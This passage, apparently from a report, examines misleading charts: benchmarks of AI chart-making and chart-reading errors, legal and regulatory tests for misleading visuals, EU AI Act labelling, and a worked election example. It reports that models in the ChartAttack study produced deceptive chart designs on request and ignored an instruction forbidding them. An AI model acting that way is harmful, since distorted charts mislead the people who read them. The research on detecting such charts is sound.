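Gemini 3 Pro nearly always produced a chart, and the chart had most of what the judge looked for, but many of the numbers were wrong or missing. The low scores for extracted values probably overstate the problem. All three models scored higher on the calculated values than on the values needed to calculate them, which suggests that they didn't list everything they had used. Even so, 0.45 is a poor score for numbers meant to go on a chart.

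Claude Opus 4.5 extracted values from the scientific papers more accurately when it received only the experimental data, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.62 when it also received the whole paper. Its scores for calculated values were low either way, at 0.23 with the data alone and 0.19 with the full paper. Someone who pastes in a clean table therefore still needs to check any averages or percentages the model calculates.

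Image generators make more basic errors. *IGenBench* (2026) tested ten of them, including Google's Nanobanana-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, on making infographics. Their average accuracy on the benchmark's checking questions was 39%. They scored about 50% on titles and chart types, and did worst on showing the data faithfully.

These systems all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. The scores are therefore better evidence of where errors arise than of how often a late-2026 model makes them.

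### Asking for a misleading chart

A model can also produce a chart whose numbers are all correct but whose design is deceptive. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would do this on request with bar and line charts. Coding models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, which anyone can download, produced a working distortion 73%, 90% and 99% of the time in three test settings. Adding an instruction that forbade such distortions changed none of those figures.

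That doesn't show what a commercial chatbot would do, because the study used commercial models only to read charts. A blanket refusal would also be the wrong goal. The freezer chart that starts at 950 misleads under one contract and helps under another, and a model given only the requested axis range can't determine which contract applies.

The researchers then tested the charts on 48 people in two groups. Both groups first answered questions about honest charts and did about equally well. In the second round, the group that saw another set of honest charts got 88.3% of the answers right, while the group that saw misleading charts got 71.9%. Unlike the ratings collected by Correll and colleagues, these questions had correct answers. But the sample was small, and the charts appeared without an article or argument that might have made the questions easier or harder to answer.

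Charts with distortions deliberately chosen to suit the question cut the accuracy of one AI reader, InternVL-3.5-14B, by 25.3 percentage points. Charts with randomly chosen distortions cut it by 22.7 points, so most of the damage came from the distortions themselves, and choosing them to suit the question added little. This is a reason to judge a chart more by its likely effect on readers than by whether its maker meant to deceive.

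### Models as readers

Nineteen AI models also answered questions about the *ChartAttack* charts. Their accuracy fell by an average of 17.2 points on charts from the main dataset and about 12 points on charts from two others. In the main dataset, accuracy fell by 41.5 points when charts stacked too many layers and 30.6 when they used 3-D effects, but only 1.4 when they had a second vertical axis. *ChartAttack* had kept only questions for which a distortion fooled most of a separate panel of models, so the drops would probably be smaller on questions chosen at random.

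*The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger test, in which ten models answered neutral questions of the kind an unsuspecting reader would ask. The test used 800 pairs of charts, and each pair showed the same data, once honestly and once misleadingly. The models gave over 16,000 responses. Turning the vertical axis upside down significantly changed the answers of all ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Only three of the eight distortions significantly changed its answers, and it noticed the upside-down axis in 79 of 100 charts.

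A changed answer isn't always a worse one, since a model may simply move from one mistake to another. The same team dealt with this in a follow-up, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*. Each question had seven answers in order, from a strong decrease to a strong increase, for example. The extra error for each pair was:

extra error = distance from the right answer on the misleading chart − distance from it on the honest chart

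If the right answer is 3 and a model answers 4 for the honest chart and 6 for the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so the misleading chart added 2 steps of error. An upside-down axis added 1.97 steps for GPT-4o, while stretching or squeezing the chart added 0.02. Averaged over all eight distortions, the added error was 0.50 steps for GPT-4o and 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The newest test, from October 2026, suggests that models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro still had this problem as late as GPT-5.4. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on office tasks in a web browser, such as choosing which region should get priority or whether to escalate a risk. An agent opened a dashboard, looked at a chart and submitted a decision on a form. Each of the 140 tasks came in two versions that differed only in whether the chart was honest or misleading.

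Misleading charts lowered the average success rate by more than 34 percentage points. GPT-5.4 completed 80.0% of the tasks with honest charts and 37.1% with misleading ones. Of the tasks it completed with an honest chart, it failed 55.4% with the misleading version, and in 50.0% it chose the action that the distortion favored. Its failures therefore came mostly from drawing the wrong conclusion from the chart, much as a person might, and seldom from confusion.

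These tasks were a stress test, since Li and colleagues started with 508 misleading charts and kept those that could plausibly lead to a wrong decision. The result doesn't mean that agents get most dashboards wrong, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4. But a reader who asks an agent for a recommendation may never see the chart behind it, and so can't notice the axis.

### Models as fault-finders

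Perhaps a model would do better if someone asked it directly whether a chart is misleading. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, compared that skill with ordinary chart reading in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a 53-question reading test, the models got 80%, 91% and 94% right, and each beat the general public's results on most questions. (Claude's score is probably too low, because the marking program mishandled its long answers.)

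The researchers then gave the models a list of possible faults, with definitions, and asked which ones each chart had. In 285 charts from which the researchers had removed the misleading feature, Claude still reported 250 faults, GPT-5.2 Pro reported 418 and Gemini 3 Flash reported 625, more than two per chart. Some of these reports may have been fair, since removing one fault doesn't guarantee that a chart has no others, and the most common report across the three models was that something was too small, which is a matter of judgment. But a checker that reports this many faults in corrected charts isn't much use to someone deciding which charts to distrust.

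False alarms matter even more outside the laboratory. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 2,604 real charts, many of them from online forums, were misleading. GPT-4.1 classified 84.1% of the charts correctly and OpenAI's o3 83.5%. Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that labelled every chart misleading would have scored about 69%.

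GPT-4.1 caught 94.3% of the misleading charts, and 84.5% of the charts it flagged were misleading. These figures imply that it also flagged about 38% of the honest ones. If a platform used it to label 1,000 charts from news sites, 100 of them misleading, it would label about 94 of those and about 345 of the 900 honest charts, so only about one label in five would be right. The share of correct labels could be higher, because the honest charts in the test came from a forum for striking graphics and may be more complicated than ordinary news charts.

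The models were better at detecting that a chart was misleading than at identifying the fault. GPT-4.1 identified exactly the right faults in 53.6% of the misleading charts, and o3 in 58.8%. In a sample of 30 of GPT-4.1's mistakes on real charts, 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as reporting two vertical axes when a chart only had several lines. Another 10 came from misjudging the size of a bar or slice. A warning that names the wrong fault could do more harm than good.

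Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms. The more recent models that Seto and colleagues tested still raised many, though the two tests used different charts and instructions.

### Checking the picture or checking the data

The checkers discussed so far had only the picture. Someone who also has the chart's data or code can use a linter, a much simpler program that applies fixed rules, such as flagging any bar chart whose axis doesn't start at zero. Tonglet and colleagues built one and tested it on charts they had generated themselves, so they could give it the exact positions and values on each axis.

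| What the checker had | Flagged charts that were misleading | Misleading charts it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linter with the true axis values, generated charts | 99.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with the picture only, generated charts | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| Linter with axis values read from the picture, real charts | 63.1% | 20.4% |

With the true axis values, the linter almost never flagged an honest chart, but it missed nearly half of the misleading ones because it had rules for only six of the twelve faults. When another program read the axis values from a picture of a real chart, the linter's flags were less reliable than random flags, which would have been right about 69% of the time. A newsroom that makes its own charts could sensibly run a linter on the code and then have a model look for the remaining faults, but readers usually have only the picture.

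They can still do somewhat better by recovering the numbers first. In the 2026 follow-up by Mahbub and colleagues, one model wrote out the chart's values and axis settings, and a second model used that description and the picture to answer the question. This cut GPT-4o's average extra error from 0.50 to 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.10 to 0.02. It made the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly worse, partly because of mistakes in the recovered values.

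Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, went further by having a model inspect the title, legend and axes separately, extract the text and numbers, and then settle any conflict between the two. They tested this on 305 questions about misleading charts, whose wrong answers included one that matched the false impression:

| Model | Right, picture only | Right, with the cross-check | Chose the trap, picture only | Chose the trap, with the cross-check |
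|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 55.1% | 71.8% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.5% | 81.3% | 19.3% | 9.5% |

The cross-check has to use the picture as well as the numbers. When a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered from an extracted table, its score rose only from 45.6% to 49.2%, because numbers without their positions on the chart are easy to mix up. The full cross-check raised its score to 60.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is encouraging, but it still got almost one question in five wrong.

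A trusted version of the chart makes some errors easier to find. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), models compared a generated chart with a reference chart, and in one example a model noticed that some bar heights were wrong although the two charts looked much alike. But readers rarely have a reference chart, and those who do would probably use it instead of the generated one.

A chart's data and code can't show whether its numbers are true, because an invented value looks the same in them as a real one. In the tasks set by Tang and colleagues, the values were often wrong before any drawing started, and a linter would have passed those charts. Catching such errors requires checking the values against the source document, as Rule 1006 lets the opposing party do with a summary chart.

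### Knowing that a chart came from AI

When a chart contains an absurd mistake, people often guess that AI made it. On a slide OpenAI showed at its GPT-5 launch in August 2025, a bar labeled 52.8% was taller than one labeled 69.1%, which was the same height as one labeled 30.8%. One would expect an image generator to draw bars that don't match their labels, and many viewers assumed that a model had drawn these. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup" and blamed mistakes by tired staff. A court would call the slide inaccurate whether a person or a model drew it.

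Firmer evidence of AI use tends to come from people who had to explain their work. Courts learned that AI tools were used to make Joshua Puloka's video and Charles Ranson's damages figure, neither of which was a chart, because the people offering the evidence had to account for it. Someone who posts a chart online can decline to say how they made it, so a checker will often have to assess the chart without knowing whether AI was involved.

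## Rules on misleading visuals outside the courtroom

A checker can judge whether a chart misleads without knowing whether AI drew it. Regulators and courts already make that judgment about advertisements, drug promotions, company reports and government statistics. Unlike a trial judge, they usually see the visual only after the public has, so a review starts with a complaint or with an official who happens to notice the problem.

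| Field | Who can start a case | Who decides | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US advertising, private suit | A competitor | A federal court | The ad is false, or true but shown to mislead consumers | An order to stop, damages |
| US advertising, consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), often after complaints | The FTC, with appeal to a court | The net impression the ad leaves on reasonable consumers | An order to stop, with penalties for breaking it |
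| US prescription drug ads | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA, and courts if it goes further | The ad is false, misleading, or unbalanced between benefits and risks | Warning letters, seizure of the product, criminal penalties |
| US securities | Investors, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Usually a federal court | An untrue statement or a half-truth about an important fact | Damages, penalties |
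| UK official statistics | Anyone | The Office for Statistics Regulation | How a reasonable person would interpret the claim | Private advice or public criticism |

None of these tests depends on what software drew the picture, whereas the newer rules written for AI mostly start with whether a machine made the content.

### Verizon's map of AT&T

In fall 2009, Verizon ran television ads with the slogan "There's a Map for That". They compared maps of Verizon's and AT&T's U.S. coverage for 3G, then the fast mobile data service that smartphones needed. Verizon's map was nearly full of color and AT&T's was mostly white. Both were accurate, but AT&T's older, slower network covered many of the white areas, so its customers' phones still worked there.

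AT&T sued in Atlanta on November 3, arguing that viewers would take the white areas on the maps to mean no service at all. According to The Federal Lawyer (2010), AT&T had a study in which 23.5% of viewers did. Verizon pointed out that the maps were labeled as showing 3G coverage, and claimed in its brief that AT&T had sued "because Verizon's ads are true and the truth hurts".

AT&T had two arguments under the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets competitors sue over false or misleading advertising. The first was that the ads were "false by necessary implication." Some courts apply this label when an ad's words and pictures together can plausibly mean only one thing and that thing is false. An advertiser can lose on this ground without a consumer survey. The second argument was that a true ad is still unlawful if evidence shows that it deceives consumers, which is why AT&T needed the study.

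Judge Timothy Batten refused to order Verizon's ads off the air. He said a skeptical person might call them "sneaky", but they were "literally true" and AT&T had not shown that they were misleading (Maisto, *ATandT, Verizon Drop Lawsuits, Verizon to Keep Airing Ads*, 2009). He was ruling only on an emergency request, and he had set another hearing for December 16 so that AT&T could try again (AP, *Judge rejects AT&T's bid to pull Verizon ads*, 2009). The companies dropped their lawsuits before then, and Verizon kept running the ads.

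Batten's remarks resembled an earlier ruling on infant formula. The maker of Similac advertised its formula as the "1st Choice of Doctors". A survey found that most consumers took this to mean that a majority of doctors preferred it, though it was only more popular with doctors than any other brand. The Seventh Circuit refused to stop the ads and wrote that "'misleading' is not a synonym for 'misunderstood'". It reasoned that surveys nearly always find some confusion, so banning every true claim that some people misread would leave consumers with less information.

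That is a reasonable worry, and the 23.5% figure alone doesn't resolve it, because some people misread any map. Testing a second group of viewers on the same map, with AT&T's older service shaded in a paler color, would help show how much of the confusion came from Verizon's design. If 20% of them also thought AT&T had no service in the areas Verizon left blank, the design caused little of the confusion. A figure near zero would have made AT&T's case much stronger.

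The paler color also helps readers distinguish where AT&T offers fast data from where its phones work at all. Someone choosing a network for fast data would reach the same conclusion from either version of the map. But Verizon's version could badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether a phone would work at a cabin in Montana. According to Verizon, AT&T's own brochures had the reverse fault. Their coverage map merged the old and new networks, with a note in small print that 3G was not available in all areas. Both companies' maps were accurate, but each favored the company that drew it, and neither showed both where 3G was available and where phones worked.

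### Net impression

The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against an ad without a competitor suing. It judges the ad by its net impression, the overall message that reasonable consumers take from the words, pictures and layout together, so a true sentence in small print may not correct a misleading headline.

In the 1980s, the cheese company Kraft advertised that each of its slices was made from five ounces of milk, and a commercial showed milk rising to a five-ounce mark on a glass. The claim was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC concluded that the ads implied a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and it ordered Kraft to stop implying this. Kraft objected that the agency had relied on its own reading of the ads instead of a consumer survey. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), the Seventh Circuit upheld the order, holding that the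 agency doesn't need a survey to find an implied claim that is reasonably clear from the ad.

The same appeals court protected a true claim that a survey showed consumers misreading, and condemned another that came with no survey. One explanation may be that a competitor brought the first case and the FTC brought the second. Competitors have an interest in suppressing a rival's true claims, while courts give the FTC some deference as an expert on advertising. The ads also differed. Kraft had chosen the number of ounces and the glass to suggest calcium, and even a careful reader could not tell from "five ounces of milk" how much calcium was missing. Verizon's maps included a clearly visible explanation, so they might well have passed the FTC's test too.

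Neither the Lanham Act nor the FTC offers much help to an ordinary viewer. Consumers can't sue under the Act, and although anyone can report an ad to the FTC, the agency chooses which cases to pursue. Both cover only commercial advertising or trade. They don't apply to a chart in a campaign leaflet or an activist's post, partly because free speech protections are much stronger there.

### Drug ads

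The US rule on prescription-drug ads explicitly mentions graphs. The FDA regulates these ads, while the FTC regulates ads for over-the-counter drugs, according to Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026). An ad fails the FDA's rule if it is false or misleading about side effects or effectiveness. It also fails if it lacks a fair balance, for example by presenting a drug's benefits in greater scope, depth or detail than its risks, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription-drug advertisements*.

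The same regulation (section 202.1) also lists faults that always make an ad misleading and faults that "may" do so. The second list includes using tables or graphs to distort the relationships, trends, differences or changes among the products studied, such as a graph that misleads because its axes have no labels. An FDA reviewer therefore still has to look at the particular graph, much as a judge does under Rule 403.

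Checking a drug ad for fair balance can reveal a fault that no measurement of the drawing would find. Suppose a drug cuts heart attacks from 2% of patients to 1% and raises serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. An ad could show the benefit in a large chart titled "50% fewer heart attacks" and the risk in a line of text, "bleeding rose by one percentage point". Both figures are right, and the chart's bars could start at zero. But the ad gives the benefit as a share of the original risk and the harm as a plain difference, so two one-point changes look very unequal. Anyone comparing benefits with harms in a chart, such as the effects of a tax, could also check whether both sides use the same kind of number.

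A drug ad also may not claim, "directly or by implication", that one drug is safer or more effective than another unless the evidence supports it. This includes ads that present comparative test data and leave the reader to draw the conclusion.

The remedies are the strongest in the table because the FDA also controls whether the company may sell the drug. Few other publishers of charts depend on a regulator in that way.

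### Half-truths in company statements

Securities law has the most precise account of misleading by omission. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a company selling shares may not misstate a material fact, or omit one if the omission makes its own statements misleading. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, the Supreme Court considered whether investors could sue a company for failing to disclose a risk. One of Macquarie's subsidiaries stored fuel oil, including the high-sulfur kind that an international rule would restrict in shipping from 2020. Moab, an investment firm, sued because Macquarie hadn't warned investors. An SEC regulation required companies to discuss known trends like this one, and the Second Circuit let the suit proceed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and sent the case back, holding that a failure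 to disclose is not enough for a private suit under SEC Rule 10b-5(b) unless it makes a statement misleading (Justia, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P*, 2024).

The Court distinguishes pure omissions from half-truths. In a pure omission, a company stays silent and the circumstances give its silence no particular meaning, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*. A half-truth states the truth only so far as it goes and leaves out critical qualifying information, in the wording that Baker and Dikkers (2024) quote in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

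Publishing a chart is never pure silence, so leaving something important out of it may create a half-truth. Suppose a company sells four products, three of them growing and one collapsing. A chart titled "Sales by product" that shows only the three growing products is misleading. A chart of the same three titled "Our three fastest-growing products" is a harder case, because the title admits the selection, but investors may still get the wrong idea of the whole company. If the company publishes no chart and says nothing about sales, its silence is a pure omission, which the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab* is not actionable under Rule 10b-5(b). The Court noted that the SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules against a silent company.

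There are two reasons not to copy this rule in full. First, an investor who sues must generally prove that the company meant to deceive or was reckless. Georgia's COVID-19 chart, which the governor's office called a mistake, might well be allowed under that test even though it misled people. Second, investors can use a market price to show a loss, but readers of a chart about crime or housing have no such price.

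### The UK's statistics regulator

The Office for Statistics Regulation is probably the closest thing to a general complaints office for misleading charts. It is the independent regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority and oversees the statistics that UK governments publish. Anyone can complain to it. According to its *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026), it looked into 167 cases in the year to March 2026, about half from members of the public and a quarter from its own monitoring. It classed 13% of the cases as mainly about presentation.

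Before the May 2026 elections in Scotland, Wales and parts of England, the UK Statistics Authority told party leaders in its *Letter to leaders of political parties* (2026) to consider how a reasonable person would interpret a statement, and to make sure it was not likely to mislead "in the absence of additional information". A footnote or a link to the data is therefore a weak excuse for a misleading claim.

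In November 2025, the BBC's fact-checking team asked the regulator about a bar chart that the Conservative Party had posted on X. The chart compared new homes under the Conservatives in 2023/24 (221,409) with new homes under Labour in 2024/25 (208,600). The first bar was about twice as tall as the second, although the figures differed by only around 6%.

The five-step check for charts works well here. A viewer would want to know whether homebuilding had fallen under Labour, and would conclude that it had halved. The figures came from the housing ministry and were correct. If the first bar was exactly twice as tall, the axis started near 196,000 and the lie factor was about 8.6. The party's choice of groups was also flawed, because the 2024/25 year included three months when the Conservatives were still in office. Redrawing the bars from zero would fix the exaggeration but not that flaw.

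The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in its *2025/26 casework themes* that the data in a political party's chart were accurate but the presentation was misleading. The regulator contacted the party, which left the chart up. The BBC then published the regulator's view and a corrected chart with a full axis. The original post had over 3.3 million views. A corrected chart is the remedy with the best direct evidence, but nobody could make the party's audience look at it.

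The regulator has also criticized Labour. In 2023, the Authority's chair, Robert Chote, wrote to Rachel Reeves, then the party's finance spokesperson, about a graphic that put UK growth at the bottom of the G7 group of rich countries. Chote called it misleading because neither its piles of coins nor its flags showed the forecasts to scale, and he enclosed an annotated version. Guido Fawkes, a right-wing political blog, quotes the letter in *Statistics watchdog slam Rachel Reeves for misleading GDP growth graph* (2023).

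A public letter is a mild remedy, and the regulator uses it sparingly. In 2025/26 it sent 111 private replies and 19 public ones. The regulator has more influence over those who care about its good opinion. The public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic accepted its criticism of a claim about how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented, and tightened its own checks. Welsh Labour deleted a post claiming 100,000 apprenticeships when the latest published figure was 77,385. But political parties don't have to follow the regulator's code, so the Conservatives could decline.

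Its remit also has gaps that would matter for AI-made charts. It leaves the media to other regulators. It will comment if a public figure quotes a number without a source, but outside official statistics it won't examine the method that produced the number, such as the assumptions in an economic model. So it checks whether a picture matches its data, but often not whether the underlying work is reliable, which a US judge would test under Rule 702. During election campaigns, when misleading charts are probably most common, it raises its threshold for speaking publicly. It opened 38 cases in the weeks before the May 2026 vote. Of these, 22 were about the elections, and half of those concerned leaflets.

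### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2, 2026, instead requires disclosure that AI was involved. Companies that provide generative AI systems must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video, audio and text their systems produce, so that software can detect that the content is AI-generated. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to start. Organizations that use AI professionally must visibly label deep fakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

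Whether a chart needs a mark depends on how the model made it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, define an image broadly as a static representation of visual information that people can see. That definition fits a chart. But the guidelines exempt source code, data labels, "simple data processing" such as a rendered frame, and output that merely arranges existing content. The Act itself exempts systems that don't substantially alter the user's data or its meaning. My reading of how this applies:

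| Visual | Hidden mark from the AI provider | Visible label from a professional user |
|---|---|---|
| Infographic drawn by an image generator | Probably required | Probably not required, unless it includes realistic scenes |
| Infographic that a model composes by summarizing a report | Probably required | Probably not for the picture, but perhaps for longer text in it |
| Chart that a chatbot plots from the user's own table | Unclear | Not required |
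| Plotting code that the user runs | Not required | Not required |
| Realistic AI video of a crash | Required | Required |
| Slanted chart drawn by hand in a spreadsheet | Not required | Not required |

The third row is unclear because of the exemption for unaltered data. A chatbot that plots 1,000, 1,020 and 1,050 breakdowns hasn't changed any figures, which suggests that the chart is exempt. But under the guidelines, a change is substantial if it affects the content's "meaning, style or intent", and an axis starting at 950 arguably does that. On this reading, only an exaggerated chart would need a mark, which would be odd because the mark would show only that AI had made the chart.

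Article 50's rules on deep fakes come closest to the older rules. A deep fake has to resemble people, objects, places, entities or events that exist or plausibly could, and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission says that intent to deceive doesn't matter, and it considers the likely audience as well as the average viewer, including children and older people, who may be easier to fool. The test therefore depends on the impression the content gives, and in some ways it is stricter than the UK's reasonable person test. But a bar chart doesn't resemble a person or an event. The guidelines' nearest example to a data visual is a television presenter walking through mountains while an AI-made animation behind them shows glaciers retreating. The Commission doesn't consider that a deep fake, and the example doesn't depend on whether the glaciers retreat at the right speed.

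Under the exception for reviewed text, a newspaper can leave the label off an AI-written article if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must at least include fact-checking, but that would not have shown that the Conservatives' housing chart was misleading, because all its numbers were correct.

If an image generator had drawn that chart, Article 50 would require a mark in the file whether or not the axis started at zero. If a party worker had drawn it by hand, no mark would be required in either case. The Commission says that marking concerns how content was produced, and that a mark or label should not affect whether the content is illegal under other laws, which in the EU include a ban on misleading commercial practices.

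Article 50 is a reasonable rule for impersonation and fraud, where the content's origin is often the whole problem, but it doesn't address whether an accurate visual misleads. On a misleading chart, a mark could at least prompt a checker to look for invented numbers.

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, even if they post a deep fake on social media. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are also exempt, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

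In June 2026, independent experts published a code of practice on how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It includes an optional EU icon for labels. It also describes hidden marks, which the law firm PLMJ lists, including digitally signed metadata and a watermark that software can detect but people can't see. Neither of these marks gives any information about a chart's axes.

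### Signed records of origin

The best-known provenance standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), also uses signed metadata. C2PA's founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or AI system that follows the standard attaches to the file a cryptographically signed list of its actions. The signature covers a digital fingerprint of the file. If someone later alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, and checking software reports the mismatch.

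The check shows a viewer that the record belongs to the file and that nobody has tampered with it. It doesn't show whether the picture is true or fair, and the coalition doesn't claim that it does. Georgia's health department could have signed its chart of COVID-19 cases, and the signature would have correctly shown that the chart was official. A missing record proves little, because taking a screenshot usually removes it.

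Provenance could do more for charts than it does now. The standard allows a record to list the files used to make the finished one. If AI chart tools listed the data table, the prompt and the plotting code, a checker could quickly redraw the chart and would have the sort of foundation that prosecutors never gave for Ira Citron's opening cash. The Commission says that the AI Act lets providers use provenance methods to meet the marking duty but doesn't require them to keep a full history of the content.

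### Notes from other users

Some social media platforms let users add context to misleading posts, whatever the origin of the content. On X, volunteers do this by writing a Community Note, and Meta has adopted a similar system. Writers can give missing context as a reason, so a post doesn't need to contain a factual error. Other volunteers rate the note, and it appears under the post only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

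In the terms of the earlier table, any approved volunteer can complain, the raters decide, and the remedy is a short explanation shown to everyone who sees the post afterwards. That explanation is better placed than a regulator's letter or a fact-check on another site. A volunteer could easily write a good note on the housing chart, explaining that the axis doesn't start at zero and the real difference is 6%. Specific explanations like this tend to work better than general warnings.

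Raters' agreement measures how acceptable a note is across political camps, which is only a proxy for its accuracy. The proxy seems good for a misleading axis, since either side can check it. It is less good for a fault such as counting three months of Conservative government in Labour's year, because supporters of each party have a reason to find the point petty or decisive. Notes also take time to collect ratings, and many never collect enough.

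### What the developers tell their models

AI companies have their own rules on true but misleading output, and these apply before anyone sees the chart. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never deceive the people it interacts with. This includes creating false impressions on purpose through "technically true statements" or selective framing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, say that by default a model should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

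As written, these rules are as broad as the older legal rules, and broader in one respect. Macquarie's silence didn't count as misleading under Rule 10b-5, but deliberate silence about something that important could under OpenAI's wording.

These rules protect the user, but a chart often misleads someone else. Suppose a manager at the grocery chain asks a model how much freezer breakdowns have risen, and it answers with a bar chart whose axis starts at 950. If the model chose that axis to make the rise look bigger, it has broken both companies' rules. If a plotting library chose it by default, the manager is just as misled, but the model didn't intend to mislead, and both documents are mainly about intent. Now suppose the manager asks for the most alarming chart possible to post online. The manager isn't deceived, though people who see the post may be. Anthropic's constitution limits its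 honesty rules to what Claude sincerely asserts, and treats persuasive writing at a user's request as a question of harm to others. A model could reasonably draw the chart and point out the axis, start the axis at zero, or refuse if the purpose was plainly fraud.

Nobody outside the company can enforce either document. A reader who sees the alarming chart online has no one to complain to under either one, and usually can't tell which company's model drew it.

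## Applying the court's procedure to an AI-made chart in public debate

Suppose two weeks before a national election, a campaign volunteer asks a chatbot for "a bar chart showing how unemployment has soared since the last election". The chatbot looks up the official rate, which was 4.0% then and is 4.4% now, and draws two bars on an axis that starts at 3.8%. The volunteer posts the picture with the title "Unemployment soars". Both figures are correct, but the first bar is 0.2 units tall and the second is 0.6, so the drawing shows a rise of 200% when the real rise is 10%, which gives it a lie factor of 20.

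No scholar seems to have proposed applying the rules of evidence to AI-made charts in public debate. Frederick Schauer, a law professor who wrote about both evidence and free speech, came fairly close. His book *The Proof* looks at how courts, scientists and policymakers use evidence, sometimes too rigidly and sometimes too laxly, according to a podcast interview (unSILOed, *Episode 222*). In a 1997 essay, he also suggested that accepting limits on speech in court implies that limits in some other settings are legitimate, according to *Adjudicative Speech and the First Amendment* (Peters, 2004). Neither argument is about charts, so applying the courts' five steps to one is an analogy that no authority supports.

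### The five steps on one chart

What a checker can do depends on what the checker knows:

| | The figures | The axis setting and code | The prompt | The purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as it draws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only what the user tells it |
| The publisher (here, the volunteer) | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| The platform | Only what the picture shows | No | No, unless its own AI drew the chart | A guess from the post |
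| A regulator | Official figures | Only by asking | Only by asking | Only by asking |

#### What the chart is for

Courts treat a chart either as proof or as an illustration of a witness's testimony. The volunteer's post has no witness, so its chart has no testimony to illustrate. A newspaper could fairly call the same bars an illustration if it printed them beside an article giving both figures, but readers would soon share the picture without the article. It is safer to treat any chart that people can share by itself as proof and apply the stricter tests.

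The purpose also determines what the chart has to show. Here viewers want to know how much unemployment has risen, and the bars make it look as if it has tripled. The volunteer knows the purpose, and the model can infer most of it from the word "soared" or ask the volunteer. A platform has to infer the purpose from the post, which the title makes easy here.

#### Whether it matches the data

The two figures pass because anyone can compare them with the published rate, but the drawing fails because its lie factor is 20 instead of 1.

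Rounding adds to the problem. A published 4.0% can stand for anything from 3.95% to just under 4.05%, a range equal to half the first bar's height, so the lie factor could be between about 16 and 26. The same rounding would hardly change a bar that started at zero.

The model can calculate the lie factor before anyone sees the chart, because it set the axis. A platform's software would have to read the values off the image, which models still get wrong fairly often. A regulator would normally start checking only after a complaint.

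Checking whether the choice of dates is misleading takes more data. If the rate had been 4.4% for most of the year before the last election and dipped to 4.0% that month, the chart would make a return to normal look like a surge. A line showing every month for five years would show whether that happened, and a model that can look up the chart's two figures can usually look up all sixty.

#### Whether the method is sound

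When a chart shows two official figures, there is little method to test. The main question is whether the model looked the figures up or produced them from memory, because agencies revise their statistics and a remembered rate may be out of date. A link to the source table, with the date, is enough.

This step would be much harder if the volunteer had asked for "unemployment caused by the new budget". No agency publishes that number, so the model would have to estimate it. A checker would want the data, the assumptions and the prompt, as a judge would under Rule 702, and only the volunteer and the AI company could supply them. If neither did, a sensible checker would give the estimate very little weight and say so.

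#### Whether its usefulness outweighs its harm

As with the freezer chart whose axis started at 950, a judge applying Rule 403 would prefer bars that start at zero, and a model can draw them in seconds.

Bars that start at zero also have a weakness, because they look almost equal. In a labor force of 170 million, about the size of the American one, a difference of 0.4 points means 680,000 more people out of work. Economists also pay attention to small changes. Under the Sahm rule, a rise of half a point in the three-month average unemployment rate above its low of the past year suggests that a recession has begun. For a voter who wants to know whether the job market is weakening, a line chart of several years would be better than either pair of bars, even if its axis didn't start at zero.

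#### What to do about it

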